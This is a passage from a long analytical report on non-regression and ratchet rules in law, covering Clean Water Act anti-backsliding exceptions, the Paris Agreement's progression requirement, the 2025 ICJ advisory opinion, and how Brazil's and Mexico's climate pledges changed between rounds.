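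Rebalancing resembles Article XXVIII more than it resembles a ban. Each side remains free to choose its standards, and the other may respond in proportion to the harm. But Article XXVIII gives exporting countries a claim only when a government changes its commitment, while under rebalancing the UK could face tariffs even if it left its rules unchanged. Both the non-regression clauses and the rebalancing rule apply only when trade is affected, and Gluer concludes that they are better suited to preventing unfair competition than to keeping protections high. A government could weaken a protection that matters greatly to its own citizens without violating the agreement, if no foreign competitor suffered.

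### The exceptions in the US Clean Water Act

A law that forbids weakening a standard can list exceptions. Under the US Clean Water Act, a factory or sewage plant needs a permit to discharge into a river. The permit lasts up to five years and limits how much of each pollutant the facility may release. In 1987 Congress added section 402(o), the anti-backsliding rule, which generally forbids regulators to replace a permit with one that has looser limits. If they tighten a limit at one renewal, the tighter limit becomes the starting point for the next.

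The rule does not depend on trade or on anyone's motives, so a neighbour who wants to object can start by comparing the figures in the old and new permits.

Guidance from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) describes section 402(o) as a conditional ban followed by additional exceptions. Regulators may loosen a limit that protects a particular river if they follow a separate provision on water quality. They may also loosen a limit when:

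- the operator has substantially altered the plant since it received the permit;
- new information has emerged that would have justified a looser limit at the time;
- the regulator made a technical mistake or misinterpreted the law;
- events outside the operator's control make a looser limit necessary, and no reasonable remedy exists;
- the operator has received one of several special permit modifications that the act allows;
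- the operator installed the required equipment and ran it properly but still could not meet the limit.

Congress made several of these exceptions narrower than they look. The exception for new information excludes revised regulations, guidance and test methods, so the government cannot justify a looser permit by rewriting its own rules. The exception for mistakes covers only limits that permit writers set using their own professional judgement. An operator whose equipment fell short may receive a limit that reflects what the equipment achieved, but that limit may still be much stricter than the operator wants. Even when an exception applies, the new limit cannot be looser than the current national standards for the industry or cause the river to violate its water quality standards.

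Courts can check how regulators use the exceptions. In 2021 a federal appeals court decided *Rio Hondo Land v. EPA*, a challenge to a 2017 permit that let a plant discharge more nitrogen. The EPA had relied on a 2016 report by New Mexico's environment department on how much pollution the water could take. The court found this reasonable and held that the EPA had properly applied one of the exceptions.

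Courts may also have to decide what "mistake" means. A related regulation, which lets the agency correct a permit before it expires, gives calculation errors as an example of a technical mistake. In an opinion published by Justia, an appeals court treated technical mistakes as a narrower ground than those available for challenging a new permit. Otherwise, an operator could reopen any limit it disliked by claiming that the regulator had judged poorly.

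### Whether a ban locks in mistakes

A ratchet can discourage the improvements it is meant to preserve. Suppose a government thinks that raising its ownership cap to 60% has an even chance of success. Success would bring gains of 10 a year for ten years, while failure would bring losses of 15 a year. The government would recognize a failure within a year.

| Rule | If the change succeeds | If it fails | Average |
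|---|---|---|---|
| Standstill, so the government can reverse after one year | +100 | −15 | +42.5 |
| Ratchet without exceptions | +100 | −150 | −25 |
| Ratchet with an exception for proven mistakes, which takes three years to use | +100 | −45 | +27.5 |

The government would try the higher cap under the standstill, but would leave the cap at 49% under a strict ratchet. Foreign investors would then have fewer opportunities under the ratchet, even though it appears to protect them better.

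Viet Nam gives some evidence that governments see this risk. In May 2022, four months after the ratchet began to apply, the Ministry of Industry and Trade's *Lưu ý nguyên tắc Ratchet trong cam kết dịch vụ* (2022) warned ministries and provinces to take care when changing laws or issuing licences. The ministry treats even one licence on better terms than Viet Nam had promised as an amendment, which the government may not take back. A provincial official who wanted to try better terms with a single foreign investor would therefore have good reason to hesitate. The letter does not show, however, that anyone abandoned a reform.

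The exception in the table's last row is enough to make the experiment worthwhile again, even though it is slow. But investors who know that the government may lower the cap again will pay less for a stake or stay away, which reduces the gain from a successful experiment. Viet Nam's temporary rule limited this problem by protecting investors who had already acted. A government could do the same for trials under a permanent ratchet.

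It matters who decides whether an exception applies. Under the Clean Water Act, a regulator, not the polluter, decides whether a permit was mistaken, and people who object can go to court. A government that relied on a similar exception in a trade agreement would first decide for itself whether the exception applied, and the other members might need years to challenge it, as the United States did when it challenged Guatemala.

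Exceptions also work better for some standards than for others. Regulators can work out whether new data would have justified a higher limit on nitrogen five years ago. It is much harder to say whether new information would have justified a weaker right to strike, because the answer depends on how one weighs the interests of workers, employers and the public.

Exceptions for errors and changed circumstances, like those in the Clean Water Act, do little for a newly elected government that simply disagrees with its predecessor. If the previous government raised the cap on foreign ownership of the railways to 60% and the policy worked as intended, the new government has no mistake to correct and no new information to cite. A voter who wanted the railways back in domestic ownership might reasonably object that the earlier government had no right to settle the question for good. Defenders of the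 ratchet can reply that foreign investors need protection from exactly that kind of change. A right to lower the cap in return for compensation would allow for both concerns.

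## What the Paris Agreement says about successive pledges

A ratchet clause stops a government from reversing an improvement but doesn't require it to make another. Under the Paris Agreement, by contrast, each new climate pledge should go beyond the last, so a government that repeats its old pledge falls short. Lawyers disagree about whether falling short breaks the law. The agreement's review bodies cannot settle the question, because the parties barred them from judging how ambitious a pledge is.

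### The wording of Article 4.3

Under Article 4.3, each party's next NDC "will represent a progression" beyond its current one and reflect the party's "highest possible ambition". The provision also allows for countries' "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities" and their national circumstances. Roughly, this means that richer countries, or those that have done more to cause the warming, should do more about it.

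Progression is measured against a party's previous pledge, not its actual emissions, and the agreement sets no minimum increase from one pledge to the next. If a country has pledged to cut its emissions to 30% below their 2005 level by 2030, a new pledge of 31% by 2035 counts as a progression, even if the country's emissions have already fallen by 35%.

The agreement also lets each party choose the unit of measurement for its pledge. Some countries pledge to reduce their emissions per unit of economic output instead of their total emissions. Suppose a country that emitted 100 million tonnes in its base year pledges to cut emissions per unit of output by 40% by 2030, and later pledges a 45% cut by 2035. If its economy is 2 times its base-year size in 2030 and 2.6 times its base-year size in 2035, the first pledge allows 120 million tonnes and the second 143 million. *Self-defined progression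 and the limits of the Paris ratchet* argues that parties can use this freedom to loosen their limits on total emissions while still satisfying the text, and gives India's 2035 pledge as an example.

The words "highest possible ambition" should rule out a token step by a country that could do more. Mayer (2024), in *The ‘Highest Possible Ambition’ on Climate Change Mitigation as a Legal Standard*, points to a similar, older American rule that sets fuel economy for new vehicles at the "maximum feasible" level. He reads "highest possible ambition" as referring to what a country can do, not to what the world needs from it. Other lawyers and campaigners had mostly tried to work out each country's fair share of the cuts needed to meet the agreement's goal of holding warming well below 2°C and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

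The two approaches can lead to very different pledges. Suppose a formula sets one country's fair share at a 60% cut, but the country can manage at most 50%. Its neighbour has cheap hydropower and could cut 70%, but its fair share under the formula is only 40%. They should pledge 50% and 70% on Mayer's reading, but 60% and 40% on the fair-share reading. Mayer objects that governments never agreed on a formula, and that the drafters of the Paris Agreement considered and rejected a plan to divide a global emissions budget among the parties.

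Mayer's own reading leaves open who decides what is possible. Another scholar, Alexander Zahar, has argued that whatever ambition a state chooses is by definition its highest possible ambition. Mayer thinks outsiders can at least hold a government to its own evidence. If its energy ministry finds that a 50% cut is feasible and it pledges 40%, the pledge is below what the government itself found possible.

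Voigt, Sauter and colleagues (2025), in *The Legal Power of Highest Possible Ambition*, want a more objective test that combines legal and scientific indicators. They accept that nobody can quantify each country's duty, but think each government must consider how well its pledge fits the 1.5°C goal and whether it could do more. Mayer had criticised earlier work by Voigt for reintroducing the fair-share approach under another name.

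The reference to national circumstances lets a poor country pledge less than a rich one. It does not clearly excuse any country from progression, since Article 4.3 compares each pledge with the same country's previous one. But the requirements of progression and highest possible ambition can conflict. If an earthquake destroyed the nuclear plants a country was relying on to meet a 40% pledge, and the most it could now achieve was 30%, a 30% pledge would reflect its highest possible ambition but would not be a progression. Unlike the US Clean Water Act, Article 4.3 has no list of exceptions, so the government would have to rely on the general words about national circumstances.

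### "Will" beside "shall" and "should"

Treaty drafters normally use "shall" for a duty, "should" for a recommendation and "may" for a permission. Lavanya Rajamani, a professor of international environmental law at Oxford, reports in *The International Court of Justice on the Mitigation Obligations* that eleven of the 19 paragraphs of Article 4 use "shall", three use "should", two use "may" and one uses "can".

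The "shall" paragraphs require each party to submit a pledge and pursue it, but none of them fixes how ambitious the pledge must be. Article 4.4 uses "should", so it only recommends that developed countries lead with targets covering their whole economies.

The word "will" appears in three paragraphs of Article 4. Two of them use it to make predictions. In Article 4.1 the parties recognise that emissions "will" take longer to peak in developing countries, and in Article 4.5 they recognise that more support "will" allow those countries to be more ambitious. Only Article 4.3 uses "will" to describe how a party's pledge ought to look.

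The choice between "shall" and "should" mattered to governments. On the last day of the Paris conference in 2015, the American delegation noticed that the final draft of Article 4.4 said developed countries "shall" take the lead. The United States refused to accept a legal duty, and the organisers changed the word to "should" as a technical correction.

### Whether a party may lower a pledge early

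Article 4.3 concerns a party's next pledge, while Article 4.11 covers the one already in force, which a party "may at any time adjust" with "a view to enhancing its level of ambition". A government can therefore raise its target without waiting for the next five-year deadline. In 2017 American officials argued over whether a government could also lower its target.

The Obama administration had pledged to cut US emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. President Trump's advisers disagreed about whether the country should stay in the agreement. Chemnick (2017) reported in *Can the U.S. weaken its target?* that discussion at a White House meeting in late April broke down over how to interpret Article 4.11.

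According to *Legal Issues Related to the Paris Agreement* (2017), a briefing from the American climate policy institute C2ES, the paragraph encourages a party that revises its target to raise it, but does not legally prohibit lowering it. Todd Stern and Susan Biniaz, who negotiated for the Obama administration, agreed. Laurence Tubiana, France's climate ambassador during the Paris conference, disagreed. She said in E&E News' *Pact architect says 'text is very clear'* that Trump had to keep or tighten the existing target.

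The strict reading suited people who otherwise had little in common with Tubiana, because if the president could not lower the target, officials who disliked it had a stronger case for leaving the agreement. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group that favored withdrawal, disputed Stern and Biniaz's argument in *Misdirected Paris Agreement Debate Fixates on Meaning of ‘May’*. Jonathan Church, a lawyer for the environmental group ClientEarth, thought the permissive reading was becoming more accepted. He wrote in *Can the US legally weaken its Paris Agreement climate pledge?* that the administration might be working out how little it could do without the diplomatic damage of withdrawing.

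The permissive reading of Article 4.11 is stronger on the wording alone. Permitting governments to strengthen their pledges does not forbid them from weakening them, and drafters who wanted a ban could have written "shall not". Supporters of the strict reading can reply that no government needs permission to do more than it promised, so the paragraph achieves very little unless it excludes reductions. But treaties often contain encouragement that has no legal effect, and C2ES reads the paragraph that way.

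Under the permissive reading, a government could lower its current pledge at will and so always make its next one look like progress, because Article 4.3 compares a new pledge with the "then current" one. Suppose a country has pledged a 50% cut by 2035. In 2028 it lowers the figure to 35%, and in 2030 it submits a new pledge of 40% by 2040. The new pledge would count as a progression beyond 35%, even though it is below the original 50%.

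Two other provisions make it harder for a country to justify lowering its pledge from 50% to 35%. Article 4.2 obliges a party to "maintain" its pledge as well as submit it. Pledges are also supposed to reflect a party's highest possible ambition, so the country would have to explain why that was 35% when it had thought 50% possible a few years earlier.

Nobody tested the point, because Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave. The episode is only weak evidence that a strict rule makes governments leave a treaty. His objections went well beyond the size of the target, and he chose to leave even though his officials had heard the permissive reading.

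### Readings before the Court's opinion

*Interpreting the Paris Agreement in its Normative Environment* (Rajamani 2024) describes progression and highest possible ambition as "normative expectations", much as Bodansky had. The agreement relies on what negotiators call the ambition cycle to raise pledges. A government carries out its pledge, discovers chances to do more, reports on its progress, takes part in the global stocktake and then pledges more. On Rajamani's reading, a government that makes a weaker pledge than its last has broken no rule, though other governments can criticise it.

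Mayer agreed that Article 4.3 creates no obligation of its own, because it says "will", but he argued that it can help a judge apply other obligations. Countries have separate duties of due diligence to make a serious effort to limit climate change, even if they need not achieve a particular result. These duties come from the 1992 UN climate convention and other sources, including customary international law (rules that states follow because they accept them as law). The duties are vague, so a judge applying them needs some way to tell whether a government has tried hard enough. Article 4.3 supplies a standard that the governments themselves accepted. If a government replaced a 45% pledge with a 40% one, the judge could count the weaker pledge against it.

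Minnerop (2025) argues in *Nationally Determined Contributions Post-Global Stocktake* that once a state has submitted its pledge and the UN climate secretariat has registered it, the pledge binds that state as a unilateral act, a promise that creates legal obligations without anyone else's agreement. What the state must then do depends on what the pledge contains. This would give an existing pledge more legal force than most lawyers think it has, but it doesn't by itself determine how ambitious the next one must be.

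### The Court's opinion of July 2025

In March 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's highest court, what international law requires states to do about climate change. Law students had started the campaign for the request, and Vanuatu led it. The court answered unanimously in an advisory opinion on 23 July 2025. Advisory opinions are not binding, but other courts and governments generally treat them as authoritative accounts of binding law.

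Several governments told the International Court of Justice that each party may decide what goes into its pledge. China, for example, called nationally determined action "the principal approach of addressing climate change". The Court rejected the argument that this discretion is unlimited, in a passage reproduced in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025).

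The International Court of Justice started from Article 4.2, which obliges parties to submit pledges but does not specify how demanding those pledges must be. It found the missing standards in Article 4.3. The judges acknowledged that Article 4.3 uses "will" instead of "shall", but they concluded that the drafters meant "will" in "a prescriptive sense", so a party's pledges "must become more demanding over time". The Court did not say how much more demanding, or how to compare pledges that use different units.

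The Court then concluded that "highest possible ambition" requires a pledge to be capable of making an adequate contribution to the temperature goal, which it took to be 1.5°C. It relied partly on Article 3, which links each party's efforts to the purpose of the agreement, and Article 4.9, under which the results of the global stocktake should inform each pledge. Parties must also explain their pledges and account for them, and the judges thought these duties would be meaningless if a party could pledge whatever it liked.

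Each party must therefore exercise "stringent" due diligence and do its utmost to put forward its highest possible ambition. The effort required of a country depends on its past emissions, its level of development and its national circumstances. Rajamani notes that under Article 4.3 the pledge itself should reflect these differences, along with progression and ambition. The Court used them only to adjust how strictly to judge a country's effort, which in her view arguably gives them less weight.

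The Court added that the pledges taken together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. That requirement is hard to apply to any one country, because a collective shortfall does not show which government should have promised more.

The Court asked less of parties in meeting targets they have already set. It agreed with earlier accounts that a party can miss its target without breaching the agreement, as long as its measures were reasonably capable of achieving that target.

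The table compares what the main readings imply for a government that replaces a 45% pledge with a 40% one covering the same emissions.

| Reading | Status of Article 4.3 | Consequence of the lower pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Rajamani | A strong expectation | The government disappoints the other parties but breaches nothing |
| Mayer | A standard for judging other duties | The reduction is evidence that the government lacked due diligence |
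| The Court | A requirement | The pledge fails to meet what the agreement demands |

The Court also held that states owe their main duties to limit climate change to all the parties. *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* (Foster, 2025) explains that every state therefore has a legal interest in whether the others perform them. Under Article XXVIII of GATT, by contrast, a country needs a negotiating right or a large enough share of the trade to have any say. But to sue over a climate pledge, a country still has to find a court with jurisdiction over the other government.

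The judges did not mention Article 4.11 in their analysis of pledges, so they left the 2017 dispute formally open. But they concluded that a party must do its utmost, which makes it harder to defend lowering a target early without a serious reason.

### Whether the Court read the treaty correctly

Rajamani criticizes the Court's reasoning even though she had acted as outside counsel for Vanuatu and welcomes much of the opinion.

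She thinks the Court was wrong about "will", given how the parties used that word and "shall" in the rest of Article 4. She reads "will" in Article 4.3 as a prediction that carries a strong expectation, which is more than encouragement but less than an obligation.

Rajamani also questions how the Court used the older climate convention. That treaty obliges developed countries to adopt policies that limit their emissions, and the Court reasonably held that policies that achieve nothing don't satisfy this obligation. The Court then applied the same reasoning to the duty to submit an NDC. But Rajamani classes that duty as procedural. On her reading, it requires a country to submit an NDC but doesn't by itself determine how ambitious the pledge must be.

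Her third objection concerns the temperature goal. The Court relied on decisions from 2021 and 2023 in which the parties resolved to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C and encouraged targets in line with it. But the same decisions reaffirmed the whole range from "well below 2°C" to 1.5°C, so she doubts that the parties had agreed to discard the upper end.

The case for the Court's conclusion rests less on the word "will" than on the provision's context, the treaty's purpose and customary law. The general rules of treaty interpretation require a reader to consider context and purpose as well as wording. Voigt and colleagues point out that NDCs are the main tool the agreement provides for reaching the temperature goal. They could not serve that purpose if any pledge were good enough. Foster emphasises that the Court read the climate treaties together with the customary duty to prevent serious environmental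 harm, which already requires states to exercise due diligence. A government setting its climate target is deciding how much harm to allow, so it is natural for the duty to apply then. Rajamani accepts this part of the argument and calls the Court's defence of standards for the content of pledges robust.

Writing before the opinion, Mayer argued the opposite. He said that a treaty's purpose helps to interpret its text but cannot override it, and that the parties have repeatedly emphasised that their contributions are nationally determined. He also noted that pledges as a whole fall well short of the temperature goal, which suggests that governments don't regard themselves as bound to match it. The shortfall is weaker evidence than it seems, because most parties also missed the 2025 deadline for new pledges, even though nobody doubts that the deadline was binding.

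In the title of a September 2025 article, Daniel Bodansky and Biniaz asked whether the opinion throws a wrench into "the negotiator's toolbox". Negotiators often settle a dispute by choosing a word weaker than "shall". If judges later read that word as imposing a duty, governments may refuse to accept even the weaker word next time. The trade examples suggest a similar risk, since governments leave sensitive products out of agreements they cannot easily change.

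Rajamani has the better argument about the meaning of "will". Negotiators who changed a single word in Article 4.4 to avoid a duty are unlikely to have created one in Article 4.3 by accident. But much of the Court's conclusion holds even if "will" creates no duty, because the duty of due diligence does not depend on that word. The remaining difference is whether a government can excuse a pledge that is weaker than its last one. The Court treats such a pledge as failing a requirement, while Mayer's reading may still allow the government to show that it did everything it could, as the country that lost its nuclear plants might.

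### Who can check a pledge

The parties agreed on the rules for reviewing pledges in 2018, well before the Court gave its opinion. Under those rules, reviewers can ask whether a pledge exists, whether it is clear and whether the government is carrying it out, but no one can rule that the pledge is too weak.

A party has to submit information with its pledge, including how it considers the pledge fair and ambitious and how it has addressed Article 4.3. Minnerop notes that these rules are mandatory from the second pledge onwards, but Rajamani points out that a party has to supply the listed items only "as applicable" to the type of pledge it has chosen. On fairness, the party also has to give only its own opinion, so a party that lowers its target can satisfy the rule by explaining why it thinks the lower figure is fair.

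Every two years, parties report on their progress towards their targets, and a team of technical experts checks the reports for consistency and clarity. Under the rules, the team "shall not" make political judgements or review whether an NDC is adequate or appropriate. Governments then question one another in a session that covers only how each party is implementing and achieving its NDC. A country may therefore do well in both reviews because its target is very easy to meet.

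A committee of experts promotes compliance in what the agreement calls a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" manner. It can open a case on its own initiative when a party misses certain procedural duties, such as submitting an NDC, but it may not address the NDC's content.

New pledges were due by 10 February 2025, and according to Voigt and colleagues only 24 of the 195 parties met the deadline. By its meeting in early April, the committee had used its power to open consideration of the other 171. This shows that it will act against large numbers of governments, including powerful ones, when the breach is easy to establish. Governments evidently had little fear of the committee, since nearly nine in ten missed a binding deadline.

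Under the parties' rules, the results of the global stocktake, a review held every five years, must have "no individual Party focus" and must not prescribe policies. The first stocktake, in 2023, found that the parties were not on track. It called on them to contribute to global efforts such as tripling renewable energy capacity, but each government could decide how. In October 2025, the UN climate secretariat reviewed 64 new pledges and found that 88% of the parties concerned said the stocktake had informed their pledges, though a government can say this whether it has strengthened or weakened its target.

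Suppose one government lowers its pledge from 45% to 40%, submits it on time and attaches a page explaining why it considers the new figure fair. A second government raises its pledge from 45% to 60% but submits it three months late. The committee can open a case against the second government but not the first. The experts may later ask the first government to clarify its figures, and the next stocktake will include its pledge in a global total without singling it out.

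Rajamani concludes that the Court strengthened the standards for pledges, but that the institutions that review pledges remained unable to apply those standards. The gap is wider than in trade law, where exporting countries can respond to a higher tariff ceiling by withdrawing concessions. A party to the Paris Agreement has no comparable right when another party lowers its pledge. It could lower its own pledge in response, but that would add to the warming it objected to.

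### Courts and governments since the opinion

National courts are not bound by the limits that the parties placed on their review bodies, and some have begun to cite the opinion. In August 2025 a federal court in Porto Alegre, Brazil, quoted it and used 1.5°C as the standard for judging the authorities' actions. The court required them to consider climate effects when licensing coal-fired power plants. A higher court overturned the decision, and by March 2026 the case was awaiting a ruling on the merits.

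In January 2026 the Hague District Court ruled for Greenpeace and eight citizens of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. It held that the Netherlands was acting unlawfully because its climate policy did not make an equitable contribution to limiting warming to 1.5°C. The court cited the ICJ's opinion to support that limit.

Both courts used the opinion for its account of the temperature goal. Neither had to decide whether a country's new pledge was a progression beyond its last, so the Court's reading of "will" did not affect either result. The Dutch case is still relevant to weakened pledges, because a national court that measures policy against 1.5°C can find a government's efforts too small whether or not its new pledge is weaker than its last.

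The parties showed much less interest. The decisions they adopted at their conference in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025 did not mention the opinion. The main decision restates the full temperature range and only "encourages" parties to align their pledges with reaching net zero emissions around mid-century, to keep 1.5°C within reach. Rajamani describes this as "studied indifference" at best and a rejection of the Court's view of the goal at worst. By March 2026, only small island states, such as Vanuatu, Tuvalu and the Bahamas, had referred to the opinion in their NDCs.

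The parties have also failed to agree on what features every pledge should have. They left the question open when they adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, later scheduled it for 2024, and then postponed it to 2026. Some governments oppose any guidance on features because it would limit their freedom to write their pledges. Others disagree about whether the guidance should cover only emissions or also adaptation and financial support. Common rules on units and base years would make progression much easier to check, even if the reviewers still could not comment on it.

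The United States left the agreement for a second time on 27 January 2026. It had already met its last procedural deadlines, because the Biden administration had submitted a new pledge and a progress report before leaving office. *US withdrawal from Paris Agreement threatens ‘race to the bottom’*, in Scottish Legal News, reported that the government had also said it would leave the underlying climate convention. Article 4.3 no longer applies to the United States, but Foster points out that, on the Court's account, the country still has a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the climate.

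## Whether successive climate pledges have progressed

Governments have made three rounds of pledges under the Paris Agreement. The second, in 2020–21, was stronger overall than the first, in 2015. The third, in 2025–26, extended most targets to 2035 but did little to lower the warming analysts expect. Countries behaved very differently within each round, and some kept the same percentage target while allowing themselves to emit more.

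### Who raised their pledges

By spring 2016, 189 parties had submitted a first pledge, most with a target for 2030. In the second round, most governments revised their 2030 target, so analysts could compare the two targets directly.

Research groups that follow about 40 governments publish one count in Climate Action Tracker's *CAT 2035 Climate Target Update Tracker*. By December 2021, 127 countries and the EU had submitted new targets. The researchers analysed 35 of them, judging 23 stronger and 12 not stronger, and did not assess the other 93. The "not stronger" group includes lowered pledges, repeated ones, marginal increases and targets that current policies would already meet, so the count does not show how many governments lowered a pledge.

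The UN Environment Programme (UNEP), whose annual *Emissions Gap Report* compares pledges with the temperature goals, assessed the second round of pledges by countries' share of global emissions. Countries responsible for 32% of those emissions had made new pledges that would result in lower 2030 emissions than their earlier pledges, according to NYU Global Public Health Disaster Journal's *The UNEP Emissions Gap Report 2021 confirms that the updated NDC's are insufficient*. The rest had promised no change or given too little detail.

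Few governments raised their targets between rounds. From 2022 until the climate conference of November 2024, Climate Action Tracker recorded 69 more updates. It judged 5 of them stronger and 37 no stronger, and did not assess the other 27. These totals appear to count each EU member separately, so the 37 may count a single EU decision 27 times.

The third round is harder to judge. By the end of August 2026, 154 parties had submitted new pledges, according to The Straits Times' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*. The COP 31 Presidency's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text from the UN climate conference in Antalya, put the number at 167 by 18 November. Climate Action Tracker lists the countries that have set a 2035 target but does not classify the targets as raised, repeated or lowered.

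A later target year makes a new pledge harder to compare with the old one. Suppose a country that emitted 60 million tonnes in 2025 had pledged to reach 50 million by 2030, and now pledges to reach 48 million by 2035. The new pledge goes beyond the old one because its target is lower, but the planned cuts shrink from 10 million tonnes in the first five years to 2 million in the next five.

Governments could have tightened their 2030 targets at the same time. By September 2025 only 13 countries, with less than 1% of global emissions, had updated them, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP*, an account of that year's emissions gap report.

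### Emissions and warming after each round

The table shows what analysts expected if governments kept their pledges for 2030 or 2035, without counting longer-term promises to reach net zero.

| Round | Global emissions (billion tonnes) | Warming by 2100, UNEP | Warming by 2100, Climate Action Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | About 56 in 2030 | 3–3.5°C | 2.7°C |
| 2020–21 | 51.5 in 2030 | At least 2.7°C | 2.4°C |
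| 2025–26 | 50–52 in 2035 | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |

The first two emissions figures come from the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC). The second is in its *Nationally determined contributions under the Paris Agreement*, which includes updates received after 2021. The third follows from the 2026 emissions gap report. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that the world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025 and that the latest pledges would cut this by 11–15% by 2035. The lowest-overshoot path back to 1.5°C would require a 45% cut.

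Both sets of warming estimates fell after the second round. UNEP's 2021 report found that new and announced pledges lowered projected 2030 emissions by 7.5% compared with the previous round, according to PBL Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency's *Updated climate commitments fall short ahead of COP26 summit*.

For the third round, UNEP's figure is slightly lower than in 2021 and Climate Action Tracker's is higher. Neither change is good evidence about the pledges, because the estimates also change when analysts revise their methods and data. In 2025 UNEP lowered its projection from 2.6–2.8°C to 2.3–2.5°C, but a change of method accounted for 0.1°C of the reduction (PBL Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025)). A year later the projection rose to 2.6°C. Anne Olhoff, a co-author of the 2026 report, attributed the increase to the American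 withdrawal and upward revisions of past emissions (NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*).

Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) concludes that the completed round of 2035 pledges did not meaningfully improve the warming outlook. The American exit explains only part of this lack of improvement. The update estimates that removing the country's 2035 and net-zero targets adds 0.06–0.07°C to projected warming.

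In *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) compares all three rounds of pledges by the annual change they imply in carbon dioxide emissions from energy. The first round implied growth of 0.6% a year, and the second implied a fall of about 1% a year until 2030. The third implies growth of 0.4% a year from 2024 to 2035, or a fall of 0.3% a year if governments also meet the targets that depend on conditions such as foreign finance. If emissions start at 100, eleven years at these rates would take them to about 107 under the first round, 90 under the second, and 104 under the third, or 97 with the conditional targets.

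On that measure the third round is weaker than the second, though the IEA no longer counts the American pledges. Rich countries' new pledges imply cuts of 5.5% a year. Developing economies' pledges imply growth of 2.6% a year, a very small improvement on 2.7% in the previous round.

The UN climate secretariat expects the third round of pledges to leave emissions in 2035 6% below their 2019 level, or 9% below with conditional targets, according to The Straits Times. Much of the gap between this and UNEP's estimate of an 11–15% cut comes from the base year, because UNEP measures from 2025. Global emissions have grown by an average of 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), which covers the latest gap report. If they grew at that rate from 2019 to 2025, UNEP's estimate would be equivalent to a cut of about 7–11% from the 2019 level.

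In November 2025 the secretariat had expected a fall of 12%, and compared this with an increase of 20–48% projected before the Paris Agreement (Stiell, in *Message to parties and observers NDC synthesis report update*). The draft decision at Antalya similarly credits the agreement with "significant collective progress" in lowering expected warming from more than 4°C to about 2.6°C. These comparisons start from scenarios with little or no climate policy, so they measure everything that has changed since 2015, including technology, and do not show whether governments improved on their own earlier pledges.

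UNEP and Climate Action Tracker both project less warming, about 2.1°C, when they include longer-term net-zero targets. But most of those targets are for 2050 or later, and a government that makes one today will rarely be in office to meet it.

### Brazil's unchanged 43%

In 2015 Brazil pledged to cut its emissions to 37% below 2005 levels by 2025, and gave 43% by 2030 as an indicative figure. In December 2020 it confirmed both percentages and made the 2030 figure a firm target. It also raised its estimate of 2005 emissions from the 2.1 billion tonnes in the first pledge to about 2.84 billion, based on a later national inventory.

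Under the first pledge, a 43% cut from a baseline of 2.1 billion tonnes allowed Brazil to emit about 1.2 billion tonnes in 2030. Under the second, the same percentage cut from a baseline of 2.84 billion tonnes allowed about 1.62 billion, an increase of about 420 million tonnes, or 35%. To keep the original limit, Brazil would have had to raise its target to about 58%.

| Brazil's pledge | Estimate of 2005 emissions (billion tonnes) | Cut by 2030 | Emissions allowed in 2030 (billion tonnes) |
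|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2.10 | 43% | 1.20 |
| 2020 | 2.84 | 43% | 1.62 |
| 2022 | 2.56 | 50% | 1.28 |
| 2023 | 2.56 | 53% | 1.20 |

Countries are supposed to revise their inventories when better data become available, and much of Brazil's 2005 total came from deforestation, which is hard to measure. If better data raised the estimate for every year by a third, a 43% cut would still require the same proportional effort. But Brazil had also stated its first pledge in tonnes, at 1.2 billion for 2030, and the new pledge was weaker on that measure. An assessment by the research groups Climate Analytics and the World Resources Institute, as reported in CarbonCopy's *Global climate plans still off track ahead of COP26, warns UN*, also found that the new plans of both Brazil and Mexico allowed higher emissions than their previous targets.

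Brazil's 2022 update raised the promised percentage cut by seven points but still allowed more emissions than the 2015 pledge. Brazil did not return to its original limit until 2023, after a change of government. Someone looking only at the percentages would have seen no change followed by two increases.

### Mexico's unchanged 22%

In 2015 Mexico promised to keep its 2030 emissions 22% below "business as usual", its forecast of emissions without new climate policies, or 36% below with foreign support. In December 2020 it repeated both percentages but raised the forecast from 973 to 991 million tonnes. This raised the limit without foreign support from about 759 million tonnes to 773 million.

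An extra 14 million tonnes is only about 2% of the limit, a much smaller change than Brazil's. But a forecast is easier to manipulate than an inventory of past emissions, which outsiders can check against records of fuel use and satellite images of forests. No records exist of what Mexico would have emitted in 2030 without climate policies, so a government can raise its own limit by forecasting faster growth.

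Greenpeace challenged the update in the Mexican courts, arguing that it was a step backwards and violated the constitutional right to a healthy environment. In 2021 a federal court suspended the update while the case continued, which put the earlier pledge back in force. In 2022 Mexico raised the target it would meet without foreign support to 35%, or about 644 million tonnes.

The suspension shows that a national court can compare two pledges and stop the weaker one from taking effect, which the Paris Agreement's review bodies have no power to do. But the suspension was temporary, and it doesn't prove that the case caused the later increase.

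### Other ways to progress on paper

The easiest way to make successive pledges look like progress is to start with a weak one. A country whose emissions are heading for 80 million tonnes could pledge to stay below 95 million, then 90 million and then 85 million, without taking any action. Russia's second pledge would have allowed emissions above its business-as-usual path, according to CarbonCopy. Governments have similar freedom when they set tariff ceilings far above the duties they charge.

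A government can also change the base year. Suppose a country emitted 100 million tonnes in 2005 and 120 million in 2013. A 30% cut from the 2005 level would leave 70 million tonnes, while a 40% cut from the 2013 level would leave 72 million, so the pledge with the higher percentage would allow slightly more emissions.

Forests give governments more room to make a weaker pledge look stronger, because forests absorb carbon dioxide and governments can choose how to count it. Suppose a country's factories, vehicles and power plants emitted 100 million tonnes in the base year. It first pledged to cut these emissions by 25%, to 75 million. It then pledges a 30% cut but subtracts the carbon absorbed by its forests in the target year and not in the base year. If the forests absorb 25 million tonnes, the country can emit 95 million and still report 70 million.

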